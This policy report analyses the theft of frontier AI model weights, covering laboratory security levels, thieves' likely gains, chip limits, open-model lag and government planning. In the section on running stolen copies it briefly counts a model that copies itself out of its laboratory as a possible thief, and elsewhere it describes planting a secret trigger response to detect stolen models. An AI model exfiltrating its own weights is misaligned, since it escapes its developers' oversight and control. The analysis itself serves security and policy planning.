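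This argument has some force for security. If two laboratories have equally good models, each with an independent 30% chance of theft over some period, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 51%. If one laboratory cuts its own risk to 10%, the combined chance falls only to 37%, because the thief can still steal from the other. That is still a reduction of more than a quarter, and the benefit is greater if the better-protected laboratory also has the better model.

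OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives OpenAI credit for this unusual requirement but finds the details vague or missing. It adds that some internal models could be riskier than anything OpenAI has released and still not clearly reach the Critical level.

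The other large developers set out their positions in 2025. Google DeepMind recommended security in line with RAND's levels, rising to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who did not work for a state.

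| Developer or group | State attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | Only broad, untargeted state campaigns | Only staff without access to weights |
| Anthropic, 2026 recommendations for the industry | Yes, at roughly SL4 | Yes, including the chief executive |
| OpenAI, Critical-level models | Public detail is thin | Public detail is thin |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Routine state operations, for the most capable models | Yes, to the extent that RAND's levels include them |
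| Meta, 2025 | Unclear | Restricts access to a few experts |
| xAI, 2025 | No | Unclear |
| SL5 Task Force | Yes, including top-priority operations | Yes, including AI models |

The last row describes research and does not bind any company. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has about 40 members from across the industry. In May 2025 it aimed to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years, which would not commit any of them to adopting it. Thiergart said at the time that the United States was not on track even to have the option.

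*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management in general, so a low score does not prove that a company's security is weak. They also measure written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than what it has written.

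Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, so an outsider often cannot tell whether they have kept a promise. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Such fines are small for these companies, but they still give them a reason to make vaguer promises.

### The cost to research speed

Security that slows research puts a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, and laboratories say so openly. Thiergart argued that dividing information as strictly as American government programmes do would incur "prohibitive productivity costs". Laboratories also employ many foreign engineers, and she considered the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. She expected few of the best engineers to agree to move to remote data centres. It was an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep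 serving customers.

Anthropic's view of isolated networks has shifted as it tried them out. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move some systems that run its models into such environments soon. It had not built matching physical security, so the prototypes did not yet test the full burden of isolation. It also gave priority to a long list of ordinary improvements, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link, and aims to finish a strong majority of them by July 2027.

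Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals and faces a 30% chance each year of a theft that would wipe out the lead. Its expected loss is 1.8 months a year, so strict isolation that halves the chance of theft saves 0.9 months. If isolation slows all research by 20%, the laboratory loses 2.4 months of work a year, and it will reject isolation if it cares only about its lead. Applying isolation only to the tenth of the work that needs direct access to weights reduces that loss to about a quarter of a month, which makes it worth adopting.

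This calculation leaves out the harm the thief does to everyone else, so a laboratory deciding on its own will tend to buy less protection than the public would want. The calculation also shows that narrow interfaces matter so much because they reduce the share of the work that must be done under strict rules, which makes those rules affordable.

Staff also have to be willing to work under the rules. Anthropic says it still has to reduce exceptions to and bypasses of its own controls, which suggests that people regularly need a way around them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking employees what restrictions they could tolerate before designing a stricter workplace. This is sensible, because a researcher who copies a model to another machine to save time creates one more place from which someone could steal it.

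## What could a thief do with stolen weights, and what would still limit the harm?

If every protection fails and someone outside the laboratory gets a complete copy of a frontier model's weights, the harm depends on who the thief is, what they want the model for, and what they need besides the weights.

### What different thieves would gain

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post by Banerjee, lists the main reasons a thief might take a model: to run it privately, strip out its safeguards, sell it, study it, use it to speed up their own AI research, or publish it. The post considers whether each would be worthwhile, but it offers guesses instead of data, and Banerjee calls it hastily written.

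A criminal group would mainly want to run the model with its safety training undone and no developer watching, which RAND calls a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief could run such a model without those safeguards.

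The group's gain is smaller than this suggests, because it can already download capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal with GLM-5.3 needs a stolen model only for what GLM-5.3 can't do. A stolen model would still add something, since CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber operations than the strongest closed American models, whose weights are kept private.

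A rival state could use the model for spying and hacking on a larger scale, and could pass it to its own companies. How much it gains depends on its aims. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China would gain only modestly from stealing a released American model, because its own companies produce similar ones some months later. A state that wanted to lead AI research would gain more from an internal model, which Banerjee considers worth stealing if it speeds up research.

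Banerjee guesses that a seller might get $100 million or more for the stolen file from another government, but doubts that it would be worth much while open models are only months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If a file worth $100 million on the day of the theft loses all its value evenly over seven months, each month spent looking for a buyer costs the seller about $14 million. The first buyer could also resell the file.

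Selling public access to the stolen model looks even less attractive. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price, and that the victim could respond by releasing its best model. The service would also expose the theft, since a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then try that phrase on the suspect service. Unlike the hidden mark that Brown and colleagues tested, this test works without a copy of the file.

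A thief who publishes the weights makes no money from it, but might do it because they believe software should be open. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because of the diplomatic cost. Publication would probably cause the most misuse, because it gives the model to far more people. If a million people download it and one in 100,000 of them wants to cause a disaster, ten such people have it.

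### How many copies the thief could run

Running a model requires loading its weights into the fast memory of AI chips. If each chip has 141 GB of memory, one copy of a 1 TB model needs eight chips, which leaves 128 GB for conversations in progress. A thief with 100,000 such chips could therefore run 12,500 copies at once. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the file at some loss of accuracy, so each copy would need only four chips and the thief could run 25,000 copies.

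Getting eight chips is not difficult. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, so the whole machine might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and a thief could rent one instead. A model that copied itself out, which Banerjee also counts as a possible thief, would need eight chips too.

The number of copies a thief needs depends on how much text they have to process, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose one copy handles 1,000 tokens a second, or about 86 million a day. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network described earlier, the AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table compares one attempt with two larger uses, assuming 10 million tokens a day for each software agent and 10,000 for each person.

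| Use of the stolen model | Tokens needed | Copies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated attack | 100 million, over 28 hours | 1 | 8 |
| 10,000 software agents working all day | 100 billion a day | about 1,160 | about 9,300 |
| A chat assistant for 500 million people | 5 trillion a day | about 58,000 | about 463,000 |

A shortage of chips therefore barely affects a thief who needs only one copy. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A novice who wants advice about a weapon needs less computing than such an attempt, because a few long conversations use few tokens. *Small models, big threats* (2026) similarly found that the harmful campaigns it studied needed only modest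 computing power. The low-compute models in that paper have fewer than 30 billion weights, less than 3% of the number in this example.

Running a stolen model for a whole country takes far more chips, which a rival state might not have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production of AI chips 100-fold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

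According to another Epoch AI analysis, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that holds the weights) as Huawei in 2026 and nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it has roughly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, leaving a gap in computing power of about 100 times. Memory determines how many copies fit, so a state that relies on Huawei will be able to hold many copies of a stolen model well before it can run them quickly or train a successor.

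These comparisons cover only what Huawei makes, but China also buys, rents and smuggles foreign chips. CFR estimates that three million exported H200s, a powerful Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. With 141 GB of memory each, they could hold 375,000 copies of the model in the example. Chip supply will probably limit what a state could do with stolen weights for years, but how much depends heavily on export controls.

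### Using a stolen model for research

Banerjee imagines a developer with an internal model that makes its AI research five times faster, and a thief who installs the model and gets the same speedup. The thief would probably get a much smaller one, because AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as the model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

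Suppose a project takes a developer 4 weeks of thinking and programming and 6 weeks of experiments, and the model does the thinking and programming ten times faster. The project then takes 6.4 weeks instead of 10, so research goes 56% faster. A thief with a tenth of the chips needs 60 weeks for the same experiments. The stolen model cuts the thief's project from 64 weeks to 60.4, so the thief's research goes only 6% faster.

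A real thief would do better than 6% by choosing smaller experiments. A sufficiently capable model might also find methods that need fewer chips, and this is the main uncertainty about how much a stolen research model would help. In April, Epoch AI judged AI's help with research to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected this to change in the next few years. In November, it tested six models, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

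A theft could also do harm through the victim's reaction. If a developer knows that a rival has its best research model but doesn't know how many chips the rival can get, it may cut short its safety testing to stay ahead, even if a shortage of chips would have kept the rival far behind.

### What the weights do not contain

A thief with stolen weights can use the model, but needs methods to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference between stealing weights and stealing methods with a technique for training models on human feedback. Someone who stole that technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every later model they trained. A thief who takes only the weights gets a finished model without the training data, the training code or the record of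 which experiments failed.

A thief could learn the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations are arranged, and some of the methods used to develop it from the weights. Banerjee thinks the thief could learn little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case the thief could try asking the model for the company's secrets.

A thief who lacks the developer's methods may soon acquire them. Banerjee notes that an intruder who can take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider methods harder to guard than weights, because methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Other developers also work out methods independently. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several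 laboratories released their own within months, and Epoch AI says some used several times less computing power.

The value of learning a method early can be estimated roughly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continues and the thief learns all the current methods *t* months before they would otherwise have had them, then

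share of training compute saved = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/8)

An eight-month head start saves half the computing power needed for a training run, and a sixteen-month head start saves three quarters. The saving is useful only to a thief who can supply the remaining chips, the data and skilled staff. A thief who lacks these would have to sell the methods to someone who has them.

A thief could also distil the stolen model, which means training their own models on its output. A competitor who does this through customer accounts has to avoid detection, but a thief can generate as much text as their chips allow. Epoch reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At 1,000 tokens a second, one copy of a stolen model would produce 4 billion tokens in 46 days, and 100 copies would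 produce 100 billion in 12 days. Epoch guesses that distillation could make up for a several-fold gap in computing power, but not a tenfold one. Distillation also mainly helps a company catch up, since the models it copies were the best of the previous generation.

The thief also lacks the developer's engineers. Running a large model efficiently across many chips requires software that suits its design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the tools and instructions around a model among the methods that improve it, so the weights alone may perform worse than the product customers use. Chinese chips add to the difficulty because, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, their software is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, though developers can still train on them at extra cost.

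A state whose engineers already run large open models could probably get a stolen one working within weeks. A small criminal group might take longer, but it could hire someone or use another AI model to help with the programming. The engineering work would therefore only delay a thief, and the delay would matter most if the stolen weights lost value quickly.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

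A stolen model loses its advantage once the thief could get an equally good one without stealing it. For a criminal group, this happens when an open model catches up. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months in Epoch's previous estimate. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

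Tests of hacking ability give similar results. In July, AISI found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

These figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Epoch also can't count unreleased closed models. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's six months gives a cautious upper figure of about 12 months.

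The thief's advantage also depends on when they took the model:

months of advantage = lag of open models + months from theft to release

The last term is negative if the theft comes after the release.

| When the thief takes the model | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
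| 4 months after release | None | 3 months | 8 months |

A stolen model's value to a state depends on how it compares with the best model the state's own companies can build. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. At the average gap, a model stolen on its release day would put China about seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

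The lag between open and closed models could grow. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. That same month, Epoch noted signs that Meta and Alibaba were moving towards closed releases. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their models, a stolen model would keep its advantage for longer and a seller could charge more for it.

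An outdated model can still do everything it could do when it was stolen. If it could help a novice make a dangerous virus in January, it can still do so in December, although by then an equally capable model may be available to download. Aging reduces the threat from hacking more, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws the old one would exploit. AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders to prepare, so it protects them only if they do.

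Even if a thief published the weights, most people who downloaded a 1 TB model would not have the machine with eight AI chips needed to run it, though they could rent one. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year, so a lack of hardware would limit the general public for about that long.

The durations below are rough and, except for the internal model, assume that the theft happens around the time of release.

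| Thief | Main gain | Main remaining limit | Likely duration of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state with a released model | Spying, hacking and wider use in industry | Chips for mass use | About 7 months, possibly up to 14 |
| Rival state with an internal model | Faster AI research and abilities it cannot buy | Chips for experiments, and any methods it did not also steal | About 10 months if taken 3 months before release, longer if it speeds up the thief's next model |
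| Criminal group | Hacking, fraud or weapons advice without safeguards | Skill, since one copy needs few chips | 4 to 7 months, possibly 12, until open models catch up |
| Seller | One large payment, perhaps $100 million | Few buyers and a falling price | 4 to 7 months to find a buyer |
| Publisher | No money, but everyone gets the model's abilities | Users' skill and hardware | 4 to 12 months until open models catch up, though the published copies remain |

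## What would a government do differently if it planned for theft?

The harm from a stolen model depends largely on how many chips the thief has and how well the likely targets have prepared. A government can influence both, but mostly before the theft, because it can't take back chips a rival has already bought or repair a whole country's software in a week. Planning for theft therefore means spending money early to prepare for something that may not happen. Most American proposals would instead spend the money on preventing the theft.

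### Has anyone adopted the premise?

The best-known case for prevention is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He wants data centres with no outside connections, physical security to match the most secure military bases, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He cites a security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme in security, China could probably still steal the weights if the theft were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could cut the chance to single digits. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because China could put it to work immediately and "any lead the US had would vanish". That claim is too strong if the thief lacks chips for experiments, though Aschenbrenner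 also expects that China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States.

Other proposals also focus on preventing theft. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a national sprint to SL5, RAND's highest security level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) would leave low-risk models alone and treat the riskiest as state secrets, with government-audited data centres and vetted staff. It also supports a bill, then before Congress, that would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI. The playbook would include "contingency plans", one of the few official openings for planning beyond prevention.

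Two proposals rely partly on threats. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes binding minimum security controls and a declared policy of punishing large-scale theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, and expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give one of them dominance.

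*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closest to planning for theft. Rosen is the former White House official who rated the laboratories below SL3. He and Covino begin with securing weights, but they also write that it is "only a matter of time" before adversaries have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they propose automated defence, early warning and emergency response. The Hoover Institution (2024) had already published a call for the United States and its partners to prepare for malicious use of the strongest models.

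| Proposal | To prevent theft | To limit harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Isolated data centres, vetted staff, a large government role | Almost nothing |
| IFP | A national sprint to SL5 | Outside its aim |
| Arnold | Security that rises with a model's risk | Contingency plans in an NSA playbook |
| *America’s Endangered AI* | Binding controls on storage, training and insiders | Sanctions, prosecution, cyber countermeasures |
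| Hendrycks and colleagues | Protection of weights from rogue actors | Chip tracking, threats of sabotage |
| Rosen and Covino | Standards for secure data centres, NSA help for laboratories | Automated defence, warning indicators, emergency response |

None of the detailed proposals assumes that the weights have already been stolen. Rosen and Covino still arrive at measures similar to those a government would take after a theft, because they estimate that China is only seven to eight months behind. A government that expects a rival to catch up in eight months has to do much of the same work, with a little more time to do it.

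Current American policy mostly concerns who may use the models and how the models behave. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview in which the government sees certain models before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. A classified threshold determines which models count. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that six companies accepted in December under an accord with the White House. They will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, convene independent board committees by the end of January, and introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the listed steps concerns stolen weights. The government may have a classified plan for theft.

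Other governments have parts of such a plan. Britain's AI Security Institute measures how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, which gives a government a rough estimate of how long it has to prepare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes the theft of weights among the incidents that participating developers should report. China has more reason to plan for using a stolen model than for losing a lead. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that oversees military-civil fusion, China's strategy of making commercial work serve the state. This would presumably make it easier for hackers to pass a stolen model to companies.

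### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release and gave access to selected defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI plans to use a similar programme, Daybreak, to offer wider access with looser limits on cyber work. The defenders use the model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before an attacker has a model that can find the same flaws. This works if

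time to find a flaw + time to write the fix + time for users to install it < defenders' head start

Suppose these take 2, 4 and 10 weeks, or 16 weeks in total. AISI found leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, so defenders who get access on release day have about 17 to 30 weeks before criminals can download something equivalent. They would finish in time, but at the lower end they would have only about a week to spare.

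A theft removes most of that margin. A state that stole the model on the day defenders got it might need 4 weeks to get it running and 2 to find the flaws. The defenders would finish in week 16, so the state could exploit those flaws for 10 weeks. Starting the programme when the developer first discovers the ability, instead of on release day, would shorten this period. Installing fixes faster would also shorten it, since installation takes up most of the 16 weeks. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed.

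Early access therefore does little good if fixes reach users slowly. Rosen and Covino say that Glasswing gives defenders an advantage only if government agencies share information well enough for users to patch in time. They want the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to run a central exchange for AI risk information. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that every business that uses software should strengthen its defences within months. It proposes that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws to fix first.

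It also matters which defenders get early access, because a thief can attack a hospital in Belgium as easily as one in Ohio, and both may run the same software. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. If it does stop them, allies might have to defend themselves against a stolen American model without being able to use the original. The government's exclusive preview could also use up part of the defenders' head start, unless agencies spend that time repairing their own systems.

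Wider access adds security risk, because an intruder can impersonate any new user and users themselves may misuse the model, as contractors did with Mythos Preview. The added risk is mainly misuse, since people who reach a model through an interface don't receive its weights. Defender-first access is the easiest of these measures to justify because it helps even if nothing is stolen, as open models catch up anyway.

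### Hardening against one's own best model

More generally, a government could treat the best model in the country as the attacker and ask what it could break. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in December 2026 the NSA said discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, which protects bank transfers and state secrets. According to Gupta, officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. A joint official statement said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

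The laboratories' security doesn't make this problem go away. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A message is safe only if

years until the sender adopts stronger encryption + years the message must stay secret < years until an adversary can break the old encryption

If switching to stronger encryption takes 4 years and the secrets have to last 10, adversaries must be unable to break the current encryption for 14 years. A twelve-month lead gives almost no protection over that period, so the government should begin immediately whether or not it expects a theft. Anthropic and OpenAI have urged immediate adoption of stronger encryption.

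Equipment that controls power stations and water systems is harder to update than a laptop. Rosen and Covino propose that the Energy Department's laboratories work with developers and operators to test AI tools for finding and repairing flaws in this equipment. They also want CISA and the NSA to run AI-driven attack exercises on federal networks, which would extend Microsoft's red-team practice to the whole government.

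Biology is a worse case, because a government can't patch people the way it can patch software. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for this reason. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, but releasing a virus can indeed take far less time than developing and distributing a vaccine. Some useful measures apply before anyone makes a virus. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against known pathogens, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling dangerous uses of AI. These checks work equally well whether the customer used a stolen model or a textbook, as long as the order matches a listed pathogen and the customer can't find a supplier who doesn't check.

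### Chip controls

Limiting access to chips does little against a criminal group, which can run one copy of a stolen model on eight of them. It does much more against a state that wants to use the model across its economy or for research. Export controls on chips therefore slow a rival's attempts to build its own model and limit how much it could do with a stolen one.

Chip export controls imposed after a theft would come too late to have much effect. Suppose a state has 1 million advanced chips and imports 50,000 more each month. Without a ban, it would have 1.35 million seven months later, when the stolen model has lost most of its lead. If exporters cut it off on the day of the theft, it would have 1 million, only 26% fewer. A government planning for theft has to decide on chip exports as though the buyer might soon have the best American model to run on the chips.

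The controls also have to work. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026), an opinion article, describes a federal criminal inquiry involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia disclosed in May that it had no chief compliance officer, and none of its directors listed experience in national security or export controls. These gaps make it hard to be confident that anyone knows where the chips went, though an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing.

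Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking shipments of AI chips and adding location checks to the chips' built-in software. *America's Endangered AI* reports that Nvidia and others are already experimenting with location checks, and envisages regulators identifying and shutting down hardware outside agreed boundaries. Reliable checks would be especially useful after a theft, because they could shut down chips the thief already has. A capable state would try to disable the checks, though, and older chips would not have them.

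### Finding out about a theft

A government can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about, and it may not know which models the laboratory had. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Rosen and Covino note that existing testing agreements with the government appear to cover only models intended for release. They want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models too. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about American internal models than American officials do.

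American agencies already watch for other kinds of copying. The NSA, FBI and CISA have jointly warned about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). But former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

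Rosen and Covino recommend tracking foreign computing power, talent and model abilities, and deciding in advance which signs would trigger which response. A sudden improvement in a rival's models would be an obvious sign, but it is weak evidence on its own. Suppose officials put the chance of a theft at 10%, and expect such a jump after 60% of thefts, but also 15% of the time when there was no theft. After seeing a jump, they should raise their estimate to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%. That is enough to warn laboratories and speed up repairs, since a false alarm would do little harm, but far too little to justify retaliation. Two or three independent signs, such as the jump plus an unexplained transfer from an American data centre, would be much stronger evidence.

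Laboratories have to be willing to report suspected breaches. *America's Endangered AI* recommends that Congress make AI a critical infrastructure sector, so that CISA could set basic security requirements and receive compulsory incident reports. It also recommends keeping incident responders separate from law enforcement. Companies that fear prosecution or fines have a reason not to report a breach. Singapore separates the two, and Australia's cyber agency has no power to enforce laws.

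The American government is moving partly in the other direction. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to keep American AI from being compromised by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors are good at pursuing a named insider. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes one such case, the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. But prosecutors are a poor first contact for a laboratory that doesn't yet know whether it has lost anything and worries that its own negligence will come up. Theft reports should probably go to CISA, with a promise that an early report won't be used to penalise the company.

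### Deterrence

A threat works if the thief expects to lose more than they gain:

gain from the theft < chance of being caught × cost of the punishment

If the model is worth 100 units to a state and the victim has a 30% chance of identifying the thief with enough confidence to act, the punishment must do more than 333 units of damage to deter the theft. If better intelligence raises the chance to 60%, 167 is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on detection, and a model that thieves can copy silently is hard to protect by threats alone.

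*America's Endangered AI* proposes that Washington declare large-scale theft of AI a strategic attack. The penalties would be sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecution and, if necessary, cyberattacks on the adversary's infrastructure. Sanctions and export controls deter less if the government has already imposed them for other reasons. A state may also doubt that the United States would start a wider conflict over stolen AI.

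Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter bids for dominance through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think sabotage is relatively easy. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. After a theft, sabotage could disable the chips needed to run the stolen weights, though it could not destroy every copy of them. The rival could do the same in return, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such threats.

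*AI 2027*, a work of fiction that forecasters published in April 2025, includes an episode in which this kind of response fails. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, a model that can triple the rate of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, an invented American company. Thieves with an insider's credentials take about 4% of the model file from each of 25 servers in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic notices the transfer. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a protected zone with no outside connections. Both sides then move military forces around Taiwan.

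The story shows a sequence that is easy to imagine, though it is not evidence of what would happen, and its authors have since pushed back their forecast for AI that can replace the best programmers. The government had just added security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, too late to help. After the theft, its first priority was preventing another one, which would not have protected anyone from the stolen copy of Agent-2. The theft also depended on a security failure that OpenBrain could have fixed cheaply. At the limit of 6 GB a day suggested earlier for an internal model, a 3 TB file would have taken 500 days to remove, or about a month if the thieves had shrunk it 16-fold.

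### Who would act

Responsibility is spread across many offices. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, with the stated purpose of keeping America in the lead, and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). Clayton would be a natural choice to run a theft plan because he already oversees the agencies most likely to learn of a theft.

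| Measure | Who would act | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Developers, CISA, software companies | Project Glasswing, Daybreak, government previews | A clear route for allies and small organisations |
| Hardening | CISA, NSA, Energy Department | Zero-trust orders, warnings about encryption | Speed, especially for industrial equipment |
| Chip controls | Commerce Department | Export rules, trials of location checks | Knowing where exported chips are |
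| Detecting theft | Intelligence agencies, FBI, CAISI | Warnings about distillation | Knowledge of internal models, agreed triggers |
| Reporting | Laboratories, CISA | California's law, a European code | A federal duty that doesn't wait for injuries |
| Deterrence | President, Treasury, Justice Department | Prosecutions, the new task force | A declared response to weight theft |
| Exercises | White House, Director of National Intelligence | Companies' own simulated attacks | A rehearsal that begins after the loss |

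Rosen and Covino propose a reserve corps of experts with security clearances who could join the government at short notice, and an emergency council that could convene them once an incident passed a set level of severity. A national exercise would test whether these arrangements worked. In the exercise, officials might be told, with 31% confidence and no proof, that a foreign service has a laboratory's best internal model. They would have to decide whom to warn, whether to tell banks and hospitals what the model can do, and whether to give them access to it that day.

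The government has had some practice briefing industry about an AI model. Mint reported that in the spring of 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held emergency briefings on Mythos Preview for Wall Street executives. Anthropic had announced what that model could do, but after a theft the government might have to give a similar briefing about a model that its developer had never disclosed.

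### Two plans for one model

Suppose a laboratory finishes an internal model, Kestrel, that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Kestrel has found 12,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the government will pay to fix them. One group of officials assumes no adversary will have an equivalent model for twelve months, while another assumes an adversary already has one.

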